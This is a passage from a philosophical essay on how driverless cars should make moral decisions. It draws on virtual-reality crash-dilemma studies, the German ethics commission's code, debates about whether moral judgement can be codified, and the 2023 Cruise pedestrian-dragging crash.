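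An intuition can be skilled only if the environment is regular enough to provide valid cues and the person has had long practice in it, with quick and unambiguous feedback. If either condition is missing, people still have strong intuitions and may feel just as sure of them. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who had a gift for predicting which patients on his ward would get typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues and didn't wash his hands, so he was giving them the disease.

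Much of everyday driving meets both conditions. Traffic is fairly regular, drivers spend years in it, and anyone who misjudges a braking distance finds out within seconds. An experienced driver's sense that the car ahead is about to pull out probably reflects real skill, even if she can't say what cue she noticed.

But Kahneman and Klein also found that experts are usually skilled at some parts of their job and not at others. An auditor may be reliable on unpaid invoices and much worse at spotting fraud. Drivers may have the same problem with everyday choices about risk. If a driver passes a cyclist very closely and nothing happens, she gets the same feedback as after a careful pass. The cyclist may be badly frightened, but by then the driver is too far ahead to notice. She can repeat this for decades and grow more confident each time. She may become excellent at judging whether she will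 clear the handlebars without learning anything about how much danger it is fair to put a cyclist in.

Crash dilemmas meet neither condition. Most drivers never face one, so they cannot practise, and a driver who faces one never finds out what would have happened if she had steered the other way. Even knowing that would not tell her whether she had chosen rightly. People who are sure they would "just know" what to do may be sincere, but Kahneman and Klein found that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is correct.

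They also looked at when formulas do better than people. A review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, found that formulas were more accurate in 63, experts were more accurate in 8, and there was no real difference in the other 65. Formulas tend to do better when the cues are weak, because they use those cues consistently, and when a task is so predictable that people's attention wanders. A long night drive on a motorway looks like the second kind of task.

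Those studies support handing prediction over to a machine much more strongly than they support handing over the moral weights. One of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for using a formula is a reliable, measurable standard of success. A formula can outdo a doctor at diagnosis because somebody eventually finds out which patients were ill, but no such finding will ever show how much risk to a cyclist is justified to save a passenger one minute.

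### One second or four

In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017) at Osnabrück University in Germany tested how time pressure affects people's choices in crash dilemmas. The 105 participants were mostly students and visitors to a philosophy conference. Each wore a headset and sat at the wheel of a virtual car on a suburban road. Obstacles came out of a bank of fog, one in each lane, though sometimes one lane was empty. They included objects, animals, people and groups. Participants could not brake and chose a lane with the arrow keys. They had four seconds to choose in one set of nine trials and one second in another.

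Hardly anyone would deliberately hit something when the other lane is empty, so Sütfeld and colleagues counted those collisions as errors. These errors occurred in 2.8% of the relevant trials when participants had four seconds to decide and in 12.0% when they had one second.

The researchers also fitted a model that gives each obstacle a single value, *v*, for how strongly people tended to spare it. Leaving aside a small effect of the starting lane, the chance that someone spares A and hits B depends only on the difference between their values:

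P(spare A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(v_A − v_B))

With four seconds to choose, a boy had a value of 2.76 and a man 2.12, which gives a chance of about 65% that a participant would spare the boy. The model correctly predicted about 92% of choices in the slow trials but only 81% in the fast ones, where the range of values also shrank by half. (These figures leave out three people who mostly chose the opposite of what the model predicted, so the participants look a little more alike than they were.)

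Sütfeld and colleagues conclude that under high time pressure an algorithm's decision can be much better than a person's, and they point out that real drivers usually have less than a second to decide. That seems right, but they may have measured mostly clumsiness. They acknowledge they can't tell whether people in a hurry have less definite preferences or just press the wrong key more often. The distinction makes little difference to the person in the road, because a driver who means to spare a child but steers the wrong way still hits the child.

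*Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, a review of 29 papers by Pucci and Gagliardi (2025), includes a simulator study of 32 drivers that supports the same conclusion. The drivers had two seconds to respond and poor visibility, and more than a third failed to spare a group of five even when the other side was clear. Eye-tracking showed that they glanced left and right less often at the critical moment.

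The effect of time pressure on people's aims is less clear. One experiment in the review found that it made participants less inclined to minimise the number of victims, and another that it made them more willing to sacrifice themselves. Sütfeld and colleagues found that people choosing between similar obstacles were slightly reluctant to change lanes, but only when they had four seconds to decide. So there may be no single "intuitive" answer that people give when they have no time to think.

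### What 189 people chose, and what the German code says

Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, gave each participant four seconds and varied who was in the virtual car's way. The car moved at a steady 36 km/h. Participants could change lanes but not brake, and the screen went black just before impact. The researchers tested 216 people and analysed 189, excluding those who stopped early or did badly in the practice trials. The table compares the main results with the German ethics commission's 2017 code.

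| Choice | What participants did | German code | Do they clash? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adult or a group of 2, 4 or 6, all in the road | Hit the single adult in 95.4% of trials | A general policy of reducing injuries may be justifiable, but the commission did not conclude that a car may kill one person to save several | Partly |
| Hit a group or drive towards a chasm | Gave up their own life in 52% of trials for two people, 57% for three, 63% for four, and about 70% for five to seven | Nobody may require car users to give up their lives for others | Less than it seems |
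| Child or adult | About 90% spared the child | No distinction by age | Yes |
| Adult or elderly person | 72% spared the adult | No distinction by age | Yes |
| A group in the road or one adult on the pavement | Drove onto the pavement in 85% of trials for two people and about 92% for larger groups | Nobody may sacrifice people who had no part in creating the risk | Yes |

Bergmann and colleagues treat the first result as common ground between the public, the main moral theories and the commission. This slightly overstates the commission's agreement, since its members could not agree on the matter. Participants spared the group just as often when this meant steering at the single person as when it meant staying in the lane. They showed no sign of sharing some deontologists' view that steering at someone is worse than failing to steer away.

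Participants differed widely on self-sacrifice, which the averages don't show. About 39% always chose the chasm, 20% never did, 17% switched to it once the group was large enough, and 24% followed no consistent pattern. The clash with the code is weaker than Bergmann and colleagues suggest, because participants were deciding about their own lives. Someone can be ready to die for two strangers and still think it wrong for a car company to make that decision for its passengers. The result also may not be stable, since Pucci and Gagliardi list a study of 15 people in which nobody chose self-sacrifice.

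The preference for children directly contradicts the code, but its strength is uncertain. Bergmann and colleagues found that about 90% of participants spared the child, whereas Sütfeld and colleagues estimated from their model only a 65% chance of sparing a boy over a man. A simpler version of that model, which gave every individual the same value regardless of age, predicted choices almost as well. Sütfeld and colleagues had few direct comparisons between children and adults, so their figure is probably less reliable. Most of the later studies in the review that varied age also found that people favour the young.

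Bergmann and colleagues also included a kneeling man because they assumed that a lower head makes a serious injury more likely. In 62% of cases people spared him rather than a standing adult. The share who spared a child fell from 90% when the alternative was a standing adult to 79% when it was the kneeling man. If participants shared the researchers' assumption, they were taking the severity of injuries into account, which the code doesn't clearly forbid. But they may just have felt sorry for a man on his knees.

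The sharpest disagreement is over driving onto the pavement, which all but 2.6% of participants did at least once. But participants did not know why the group was in the road. Bergmann and colleagues suggest repeating the test with people who are clearly careless or reckless, and the results might be quite different. Every pavement trial also involved at least two people in the road, so the results don't show what participants would do about one child in the road and one adult on the pavement.

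The sample was young, with an average age of 24, and two thirds male. About a third came from a city hall and a vehicle inspection site, and the rest from the university. Nobody was in danger, which matters most for the finding on self-sacrifice. The researchers also concede that a series of trials with different numbers of people may have suggested to participants that they were meant to do arithmetic. *How does the method change what we measure?* reports two studies of traffic dilemmas in which virtual reality and written questions gave largely the same results. This makes the virtual-reality findings easier to compare with surveys, but gives less reason to think that they reveal what people would do in a real car.

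In FitzGeorge-Balfour's *Should ethics or human intuition drive the moral judgments of driverless cars?* (2018), Bergmann says the evidence suggests that people would not be happy with cars that followed the commission's guidelines. He may be right. He and his colleagues mention other data in which people's choices in traffic dilemmas closely matched what observers found acceptable. But his own experiment tested what people do at the wheel, and they may expect something different from a machine. His participants also couldn't slow down, so the experiment didn't test the decisions that come before a critical situation, such as how to weigh speed against danger. Bergmann called for research on those decisions.

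### From what people choose to what is right

The philosopher Geoff Keeling (2017) raised two objections to designing cars around choices like these in a commentary on *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*. In that paper, Sütfeld and colleagues had argued that people's moral judgements depend heavily on context, that our intuitions contain no "ground truth" that holds in every context, and that a car should therefore decide as humans do in the same context.

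Keeling thinks that appealing to how intuitions vary between situations commits Sütfeld and colleagues to particularism, the view that no set of general principles determines what is right in every situation, so each case has to be judged separately. He objects that varying intuitions don't establish particularism, since they could vary because some are mistaken or because one principle requires different things in different places. For example, the principle "Don't put people in more danger than the journey justifies" requires driving very slowly past a school at drop-off time but allows 100 km/h on an empty motorway. Sütfeld and colleagues could reply that they were only describing intuitions and have no view on particularism, but then they would need some other reason for a car to copy people's choices.

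Keeling's other objection applies even if particularism is true. Either Sütfeld and colleagues are inferring what a car ought to do from what people do, which is invalid, or they believe that people's snap choices determine what is right, which needs an explanation. Keeling doubts there is a good one. People can't think clearly when they are about to crash, and nobody expects them to. A car's designers are under no such pressure and can make an informed judgement, so it is odd to have them imitate somebody who could not. He would start from one of the best moral theories, such as utilitarianism or contractualism, rather than from snap judgements, even if the car later learned to make better decisions.

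This is a convincing argument against copying snap choices directly, but it doesn't follow that the choices are worthless as evidence. Keeling's own proposal also needs some way to tell which moral theories are good, and philosophers usually judge theories partly by what they imply about particular cases.

Bergmann and colleagues have a better answer, which comes from John Rawls. They agree that their data alone can't establish what anyone ought to do. They want a reflective equilibrium, the state reached by revising principles and considered judgements in light of each other until they fit together. Suppose someone thinks a car may drive onto the pavement and hit one person to save two, but also accepts the principle that nobody may shift a danger onto people who had no part in creating it. She can't keep both unchanged. She asks whether she would still favour swerving if the two in the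 road had been looking at their phones, or if she were the one on the pavement with her back to the traffic. If she wouldn't, she gives up the judgement; otherwise she weakens the principle, perhaps with an exception when many lives are at stake, and then checks what the new version implies in other cases.

People's reactions and the principles therefore both count as evidence, but neither is final. Bergmann and colleagues think a society can do something similar. In their view, Germany's commission should explain its norms and people should discuss them. If this does not change people's attitudes much, the norms need to be reconsidered.

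The weak point in Bergmann and colleagues' use of reflective equilibrium is that they start from choices made in four seconds with no brake pedal, which aren't the considered judgements Rawls meant. They conclude, for example, that there is no equilibrium on age because the choices and the code disagree, but they don't report asking participants whether they stood by what they had done. Some might well have changed their minds. In one experiment that Pucci and Gagliardi review, about 70% of participants pushed a man off a footbridge in virtual reality to save five others, while only 20% endorsed doing so in a survey. It would be easy to ask Bergmann's participants again a week later, show them the commission's reasons and see which choices they still defended.

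### Whether judgements about crash dilemmas deserve any trust

Königs (2022), in *Of trolleys and self-driving cars*, would give little weight even to the answers people gave a week later. He starts from the trolley problem, which he treats as a paradox. Most people accept diverting the trolley but not pushing a man off a bridge to stop it, yet the two cases don't seem to differ in any way that matters morally. If they don't, either both acts are permissible or neither is.

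One way out is to find a principle that explains why the cases differ, such as a distinction between intending harm and merely foreseeing it. This would also help with driverless cars, because a distinction that matters on a railway track probably matters on a road. But philosophers have not agreed on one in more than 40 years of looking. Königs thinks the psychologist Joshua Greene's findings make success even less likely. Greene found that most people object to pushing the man off the bridge but accept dropping him through a trapdoor by pulling a switch. A respectable moral principle that allows the trapdoor but not the push is very hard to think of.

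Königs concludes that intuitions about particular trolley cases respond to factors that don't matter morally. Crash dilemmas closely resemble trolley cases, so he thinks ethicists should discount people's intuitions about them too and rely on more general judgements. His examples include the judgements that killing fewer people is better than killing more, that people in cars must not shift risk onto cyclists and pedestrians, and that killing someone who is taking part in traffic is more acceptable than killing someone sitting in a pavement café.

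Königs considers the reply that trolley stories mislead people because they are so artificial, and that intuitions about realistic crashes might be more reliable. He answers that nobody has shown artificiality to be the cause, and that studies of driverless cars use simplified stories too. More realism would also bring in probabilities, which people handle badly. Another reply is that general principles only summarise reactions to many cases, so they can't be more reliable than those reactions. Königs responds that trolley cases would be a tiny fraction of the cases behind those principles, and people's reactions to the rest may be sound.

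He grants in a footnote that his argument allows for reflective equilibrium, provided that the method gives less weight to judgements people have reason to think unreliable. If he is right, the choices of the participants who drove onto the pavement provide little evidence against the German code. But ignoring those choices doesn't show that the code is right. His list of general judgements includes both "kill fewer people" and "spare those who aren't involved", which conflict when two people are in the road and one is on the pavement.

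The argument is also limited in scope. Königs says that intuitions may still deserve a lot of credit in areas far enough from trolley cases, and most driving seems far enough from them. A driver's considered judgement that she should have waited behind a cyclist doesn't depend on any odd difference between pushing someone and dropping them through a trapdoor. She may be wrong about the size of the risk, but data from a driverless car could correct that without changing her view of what she owes the cyclist.

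Königs admits that even good general principles take skill and judgement to apply. A cyclist is taking part in traffic and someone at a café table isn't, but it is much less obvious whether a man who has stepped off the kerb for a moment to let a pram go by is taking part.

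## Whether moral judgement can be written down as rules

A programmer could deal with the man who steps off the kerb for a pram by adding a rule that anyone who leaves the pavement for less than three seconds still counts as uninvolved. She would soon need another rule for the man who steps off for two seconds to hail a taxi. Some philosophers think she would never finish adding rules, because moral judgement is not codifiable, meaning that nobody can express it fully as rules that work without further judgement. If they are right, a car that only follows rules will always lack some of the moral judgement that a good driver has.

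### The argument and its roots

The philosophers Purves, Jenkins and Strawser built an objection to autonomous weapons on this idea in 2015. As Philosophical Disquisitions (2015) reconstructs it, a weapon could exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement were codifiable, and it isn't, so no weapon can. The three philosophers hoped to find an objection that would count against weapons without also counting against driverless cars. But these steps don't depend on anything peculiar to weapons, and the argument transfers to the road easily enough:

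1. Acting well in a driver's place requires moral judgement.
2. Nobody can reduce moral judgement to rules.
3. A machine can only follow rules.
4. So a machine cannot act well in a driver's place.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true and "rules" means the same thing in the second as in the third.

The claim that moral judgement can't be reduced to rules owes most to John McDowell's 1979 paper *Virtue and Reason*. McDowell took from Aristotle the idea that the best generalisations about how to behave hold only for the most part. However carefully someone drew up a moral code, he argued, there would be cases in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". For example, a code for driving might include the rule that a car must never cross a solid centre line. But the car should cross the line to get round a fallen cyclist if waiting would block the ambulance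 coming for him. It still shouldn't cross where a bend hides the oncoming traffic, unless a police officer at the bend is waving it through. Each correction is easy to write once somebody has thought of the case. But McDowell's point is that the code can't be how that person recognises the need for a correction, because the code gave the wrong answer.

That shows she knows something the present code leaves out, but it doesn't show that no code could include it. Kahneman and Klein's nurses couldn't at first explain their judgements either, yet researchers obtained a list of signs from them. A history of incomplete codes fits McDowell's prediction, but it also fits the view that moral codes are long and people haven't worked very hard on the ones for traffic.

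Jonathan Dancy's particularism would give McDowell firmer support. Dancy rejects general principles altogether, and argues that a consideration can favour an act in one situation and count against it in another. On a quiet street, it is kind to stop and wave a pedestrian across because she gets to cross sooner. On a road with two lanes in each direction, crossing sooner may be a reason not to wave her across, since she would walk out in front of a driver in the next lane who can't see her. If every consideration can vary in this way, any list of what counts for and against an act will be wrong in some situations.

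The usual reply is that a deeper reason, her safety, counts in favour of an act on both roads, even though waving her across helps her on one and endangers her on the other. This reply would suit engineers, because a planner that estimates her risk under each manoeuvre can handle both roads with one rule. To answer it, Dancy would have to find a case in which her safety counts for nothing or counts against an act, and ordinary traffic offers few.

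In 1930, W. D. Ross took a middle position, arguing that there are several basic duties, such as not harming people, keeping promises and helping others. Each always counts, but they have no fixed ranking, so when they conflict a person has to look closely at the situation and judge which matters more. On Ross's view, an engineer could write down the list of duties but not the method for deciding between them. He could accept most of the principles in the Munich planner and still object to its constant weights. If delay has a weight of 6 on every trip, it counts the same whether the passenger is going to the cinema or is in labour. The engineers can add a higher weight for emergencies, but Ross would expect them to keep finding cases that need further adjustments.

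### A program built on Ross, and one without intuition

The machine ethics researchers Anderson and Anderson tried to get a computer to do the part that Ross left to judgement. Hooker and Kim describe one of their cases in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*. A patient refuses a medicine that would make her slightly more comfortable, and a care system must decide whether to notify an overseer. Notifying scores +1 for the patient's benefit and −2 for her autonomy, while keeping quiet scores −1 and +2. Neither harms her. Medical ethicists thought the system should keep quiet. From enough verdicts like this one, the program derived the general principle that a system should challenge a patient's decision if the decision is not fully autonomous and there is either some harm or a severe loss of benefit.

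So in one narrow field, a program turned case-by-case weighing into a one-sentence rule. That is some evidence against the claim that such weighing can never become a rule, although McDowell would expect the rule to fail on a patient unlike those in the cases it was drawn from.

Another objection, from Hooker and Kim, is that it is odd to build machines because human judgement is unreliable and then train them on human intuitions. They doubt that professional ethicists have better intuitions than anyone else, though they concede that the research they cite examined whether ethicists live by their beliefs, not the intuitions themselves. The program also has no agreed answer to learn from where ethicists disagree. Anderson and Anderson would not let a machine choose in such cases, but a moving car can't avoid choosing.

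The scores are also a problem. Suppose a company could benefit 10,000 shareholders by getting an innocent manager sent to prison. To forbid this, the program would have to score the wrong done to her at −10,001, but with only one shareholder, −2 would be enough. Hooker and Kim see no reason why the value of her autonomy should depend on how many people stand to gain. That would be a reason for a planner to use hard constraints as well as weights to protect people.

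Hooker and Kim want principles that come from reason alone. They treat an action as a plan of the form "if these reasons apply, do this", and they hold that anyone who takes some reasons to justify an act must accept that they justify it for everybody. A plan is then acceptable only if the person could rationally believe it would still work if everyone with the same reasons followed it. In their notation, where C stands for the reasons, A for the act and a for the person:

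◇P( C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x (C(x) ⇒ A(x)) )

Suppose a driver passes a long queue for a motorway exit and cuts in at the front to save time. If everyone who wanted to save time did this, the next lane would be just as slow and nobody would gain anything. The plan fails the test of whether it would still work if everyone adopted it, so nobody needs an intuition about queue-jumping to reject it.

People could cheat the test by describing their plans very narrowly. Hooker and Kim's example is an ambulance driver who puts on the siren because he is late for a meeting with his boss. A plan that covers only such meetings would pass, because this misuse of the siren would be too rare for the city to crack down on. Hooker and Kim therefore require a plan to be as general as the person's true reasons. The driver's are probably that it is important to be on time and the siren will get him there. But somebody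 has to work out those reasons and describe the case properly before applying the formula, and describing it properly is a large part of what McDowell meant by judgement.

The test also gives little guidance on everyday choices about risk. A driver who passes a cyclist closely to save a few seconds would still save that time if every driver did the same, so the plan passes the test. Hooker and Kim add a principle against plans that a person must rationally expect to interfere with what other people are doing, for instance by injuring them. But most close passes injure nobody. To set the car's passing distance, an engineer needs a figure for how small the chance of injury has to be, and it is hard to derive one from this principle.

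### What the German commission's rule 8 establishes

In Rule 8 of the German code, the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving held that a decision in a genuine dilemma, such as a choice between one life and another, depends on the actual situation, including the unpredictable behaviour of the people in it. Engineers therefore can't clearly standardise such decisions or program them to be "ethically unquestionable". The rule looks like official support for the view that nobody can codify moral judgement.

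The last part is surely true, but no human choice between two lives is ethically unquestionable either, so it is no reason to prefer a human driver. The part about standards is more doubtful, because the commission's own rule 9, which bans choosing victims by age or gender, is a standard for dilemmas. A car can follow it even though it leaves many cases open. The commission must have meant that no standard could be complete, and on that reading rule 8 allows engineers to write partial ones.

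The commission had a better argument, drawn from criminal law. In Germany, a driver who kills one person in an emergency to save several others acts unlawfully, but a court may find afterwards that she was not to blame. That verdict takes account of the special circumstances, and nobody can readily turn it into a general rule in advance. It also excuses the driver without recommending what she did. This is a good reason not to program cars to make the choices that courts forgive in people, but it doesn't show that braking and staying in lane require judgement that can't be written down as rules.

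### How complete the rules need to be

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser could support their claim that acting well requires moral judgement with just war theory, which expects soldiers to be moral agents who respond to moral reasons. Road traffic has no such tradition. A driving examiner checks that a learner stops for pedestrians and doesn't ask why she stopped. The same 2015 paper argues separately that the reasons matter anyway. If a car only has to do what a person with good judgement would do, the question is whether rules can bring its behaviour close enough to that person's.

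Driving raises a far narrower range of moral questions than life in general. A car never has to decide whether to forgive a friend or report a colleague. It can do little more than steer, speed up, slow down, wait, signal or ask for help, and its operator can keep it away from places where its rules don't work, as the German government suggested for some level crossings. But the situations it may come across are much less limited. They include funerals, floods, police officers slowing the traffic on purpose and a woman trying to coax a cat from under the wheels, and there is no obvious end to the situations that could make one of its actions wrong.

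Fisher, List and colleagues, in *Engineering Moral Machines*, reported on a 2016 seminar at which philosophers and computer scientists discussed how to write morality down. They accepted that nobody had a complete formal version of common-sense morality, and that moral rules are often vague, depend on context and conflict with one another. One proposal they describe, by Dietrich and List, does account for context. It uses a function R that takes the set X of things an agent could do and returns the subset R(X) that is permissible. The function is generated from a specification of which properties of the options matter in a given context and a ranking of sets of properties from better to worse. An option is permissible if no other available option has a better set of the properties that matter in that context.

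Whether a manoeuvre will startle somebody might matter beside a horse but not beside a lorry, and the format can record this. So dependence on context doesn't by itself prevent anyone from writing morality down. A particularist needs the stronger claim that the list of contexts is endless, or that only someone who already has moral judgement can recognise the context.

Incomplete rules may still be good enough. Human drivers use many of them, such as leaving a two-second gap, and mostly don't work out their duty to the driver in front each time. Fisher and colleagues suggest that an agent with limited time and information might even do better by following rules than by calculating the best outcome. A programmer can also write a rule for cases the other rules don't cover, the obvious one being to stop and get help.

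Stopping can also cause harm, though. FreightWaves' *Why Robotaxis Keep Failing While AV Trucks Take the Slow Road* reports that by August 2023 San Francisco's fire chief had documented 55 cases that year of robotaxis interfering with emergency crews. Some had frozen at emergency scenes for up to half an hour. A fallback rule needs exceptions like any other rule, but a car that has stopped because it can't interpret a scene is poorly equipped to recognise them.

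Self-driving cars can break a rule even when it is clear and undisputed. Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, a duty that is easy to write down as a rule. In a December 2025 letter cited by FreightWaves, Austin's school district said Waymo's cars had gone past stopped school buses at least 19 times since the start of the school year. Five of these cases came after the company said it had updated the software to fix the problem.

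### The Cruise collision

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a woman in San Francisco, stopped, and drove on with her underneath. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators after the crash, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) released both reports, with parts of Exponent's blacked out.

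The woman had crossed against the signal. She had passed in front of the Cruise car and stopped in the next lane, where a Nissan with a human driver hit her at about 22 mph without braking. The impact threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which hit her 2.9 seconds later at 18.6 mph. The Cruise car stopped for about a twentieth of a second, then began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped again only because its sensors detected one wheel turning differently from the others.

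*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, a notice published by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, explains that Cruise's software would often respond to a collision by pulling the car over out of traffic, and in other cases by stopping and staying where it was. Exponent found that the software chose wrongly because it had misjudged where the woman was. Just before the impact, the laser sensors detected only her raised leg, so the software located her at the side of the car and inferred a side impact, which called for pulling over. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane and didn't need to pull over, but its map had the edge of the lane wrong. The software had also stopped identifying her as a pedestrian, but this didn't affect its response, because after a collision it treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person.

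On this account the car applied a sensible rule to false information. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser distinguish between factual mistakes, moral mistakes, and practical mistakes such as reacting too late. They concede that machines may make fewer factual and practical mistakes than people. In this case the car made a factual mistake that few people would make. Exponent concluded that an alert and attentive human driver would have known that some sort of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating.

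But the rule was also bad, because it let the car move off almost at once based on an estimate of where an injured person was. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, argues that a car should not move after a collision until the position of every vulnerable person is unambiguous, including anyone who might be underneath it, and that it should also wait briefly for remote assistance. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already pulling over. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) also concludes that waiting for remote confirmation could have prevented the dragging. Koopman suggests that Cruise's designers may have been responding to fierce criticism of stranded robotaxis blocking streets. If so, people made the moral mistake months earlier, when they gave too much weight to clearing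 the road and too little to the chance that somebody was under the car.

The crash fits McDowell's prediction closely. Cruise wrote a reasonable-looking code, an unplanned case came up, and applying the code mechanically was horribly wrong. A human driver would have felt the bump and known that the usual routine no longer applied. Yet the missing rule is easy to state. The case wasn't morally subtle either, since nobody thinks clearing a lane is worth dragging a woman along the road. The car lacked a way to detect that it might have misread the scene, and programmers can partly provide that with rules too, for instance by making the car stay put whenever a person it was tracking disappears.

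Cruise recalled 950 of its driving systems because, in its words as quoted by NHTSA, a car might pull over "when a pullover is not the desired post-collision response". This description identifies the bad cases only by what people would have wanted. To fix the rule, Cruise needed a test that the car itself could carry out, and any such test can miss a case.

The Nissan had a human driver, who hit the woman without braking and fled, so the case does not show that she needed a human in charge of the vehicle. Exponent compared the driverless car with an attentive and conscientious driver, which is a fair standard for what such a car should do but a poor guide to what replacing human drivers would change.

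Cruise paid for both inquiries, and Koopman advises readers to assume that they put the company in the best possible light. FreightWaves reports that in November 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. The most damaging findings are probably still reliable, since Cruise had no interest in having its consultants conclude that a human driver would have stayed put. The more favourable ones deserve more suspicion. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman, and that even a car that reacted to the Nissan's collision might have. But Exponent also calculated that the car could have avoided her by braking when she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. The car sent the command to brake half a second after she landed.

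### Machines that learn from examples

Koopman also criticises the car for accelerating from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, before anyone hit her. It sped up because it predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. California law requires drivers approaching someone in a crosswalk to use "all due care" and to slow down or do whatever else is necessary to protect them. Drivers need their own judgement to apply a rule like "due care". Cruise's car had no such clause to interpret. Its predictions came from a neural network that had learned from data how people and vehicles move, and nobody had written a rule for when a pedestrian would be out of the way.

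So the car's collision response seems to have followed categories that engineers had set out, while its prediction came from learning. The premise that a machine can only follow rules is false for many of the systems now on the road, if "rules" is used in McDowell's sense. When he denies that moral judgement can be reduced to rules, he means moral rules that one person could state and another could apply. A trained network may contain none of those. Every program does follow rules in the sense that a processor carries out its instructions one after another. But a brain presumably obeys the laws of physics, and nobody infers from this that its owner's moral judgement can be written down as rules.

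Philosophical Disquisitions makes a similar objection, that a machine could infer its own principles from a large set of sample cases, or that engineers might one day copy the workings of a human brain. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser gave a partial answer by citing the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that a computer depends on a list of separate instructions, which could never reproduce all the tacit knowledge behind human decisions. His argument applies much better to a hand-written program than to a trained network. The three also mentioned other things that judgement might require, including consciousness, practical wisdom and the capacity to reach a reflective equilibrium, without choosing between them. Any of these might rule out a machine that learns, but relying on them means giving up the argument that moral judgement can't be written down as rules. A new argument would have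 to explain, for example, why a car must be conscious to pass a cyclist considerately.

Learning moral judgement from examples has its own difficulties. Fisher and colleagues note that a trained system needs no complete moral theory, only a rich enough set of moral problems with the right answers attached. But people disagree about the right answers. The system may also be unable to explain its choices, whereas engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that explicit rules work as intended. McDowell's problem of unforeseen cases remains, because the system may meet a situation unlike anything in its training data. A network will produce some response to a woman flung across from the next lane, but its designers have little reason to trust that response. Cruise's network had not predicted that the Nissan or the woman would enter the car's path.

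A language model, which learns from huge amounts of text to continue a passage plausibly, looks like a better candidate for a machine with moral judgement. It can give a verdict, with reasons, on a description of almost any road scene without being given a list of duties to cyclists. The natural way to test its judgement is to give the same dilemmas to the model and to people and count how often they agree.

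High agreement with people's survey answers would be limited evidence of moral judgement. Agreeing with most of Bergmann's participants would include steering at a bystander on the pavement, which the German code forbids. Königs also thinks human intuitions deserve the least trust in crash dilemmas. A simple table of survey results would match the majority on every dilemma in the survey without having any judgement, and it would have no answer to a new dilemma.

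A more revealing test would be to change the cases and see whether the verdicts change when they should. Someone could ask a model whether the car should swerve, and separately whether it should stay in its lane. If those were the only options and the model answered "no" to both, its verdict would depend on how the question was worded. People fail tests of this kind too, as the push and the trapdoor show, so one failure wouldn't prove that a model lacks judgement. But if its verdicts stayed the same when the question was reworded, and changed when the pavement was empty or the person in the road was a mannequin, the model would be doing much of what people want from judgement, whether or not anyone could write down how.

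Even then, the model would have a great deal of help in the test. A model that read "a woman is crouching beside the front wheel, trying to coax out a cat" would very probably advise waiting. But whoever wrote that sentence had already picked out the woman, the wheel and the cat from everything else in view, which a car on the street has to do itself.

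## Whether right behaviour is enough without a moral agent behind it

Suppose engineers build a driverless car that detects a woman coaxing a cat from under the wheel, and waits. For years it gives cyclists as much room as a considerate driver would and slows down near schools before any child appears. It still doesn't care about the cat, the cyclists or the children. Some philosophers think this matters even if nobody on the street could tell the difference, but they disagree about what is missing. It might be a reason for acting, a life in which the decision could weigh on whoever made it, or somebody to blame when the car hurts a person.

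### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, have a second objection to autonomous weapons besides their claim that moral judgement can't be written down as rules. It would apply even to a weapon that decided as well as any soldier:

1. When an agent decides who lives and who dies, the agent's reasons matter morally, as well as what the agent does.
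2. A machine cannot act for moral reasons.
3. So there is a moral objection to letting a machine decide who lives and who dies, however well it decides.

They support the first premise with two imaginary soldiers. One is a racist who kills only legitimate targets, but out of hatred. The other is a sociopath who follows the laws of war although moral reasons mean nothing to him. Most people would be uneasy about sending either man to war, and more uneasy about an army with a policy of recruiting such men. The three philosophers think deploying autonomous weapons would be like adopting that policy.

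The second premise depends on what it takes to act for a reason. On one account, a person must have something like a belief that a consideration favours the act. On another, the consideration must strike her as important when she thinks about acting. Purves and colleagues think software can meet neither condition. In the Munich planner, the risk to a cyclist is a number that changes the car's path, but nothing in the car regards the cyclist's safety as a reason to keep away.

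The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* objects that arguments like this rely on an outdated picture of AI and neglect machine learning. The objection is fair against the claim that machines only follow rules somebody wrote. But a network that has learned to slow down near schools may have no more attitude towards children than a thermostat has towards the cold. Learning lets a car respond to more of the things that matter, but that isn't obviously the same as responding to them because they matter.

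The first premise is easier to resist, at least on the road. Suppose a driver gives cyclists plenty of room only because he is afraid of scratching his paintwork. People may think less of him, but a cyclist is as safe beside him as beside a kinder driver, and nobody would take away his licence. Some of the unease about him comes from expecting him to pass closer in a rented car. Testers can check a driverless car for such inconsistency directly, so its lack of good motives is less worrying if they test it thoroughly.

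There can also be good reasons for a machine's behaviour when the machine itself has none. A traffic light stops cars so that people can cross, and that reason belongs to whoever installed it. Purves and colleagues could reply that a traffic light never chooses between people, but their emphasis on choosing has an awkward result. They concede that their objection would apply to a landmine improved to tell soldiers from civilians but not to an ordinary one, because only the improved one chooses whom to kill. They would, however, weigh the objection against the civilians the improved landmine spares. By the same reasoning, the objection applies to a car that steers around people but not to one that drives straight on regardless. If so, it can't be a strong objection to self-driving cars.

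### What separates a car from a weapon

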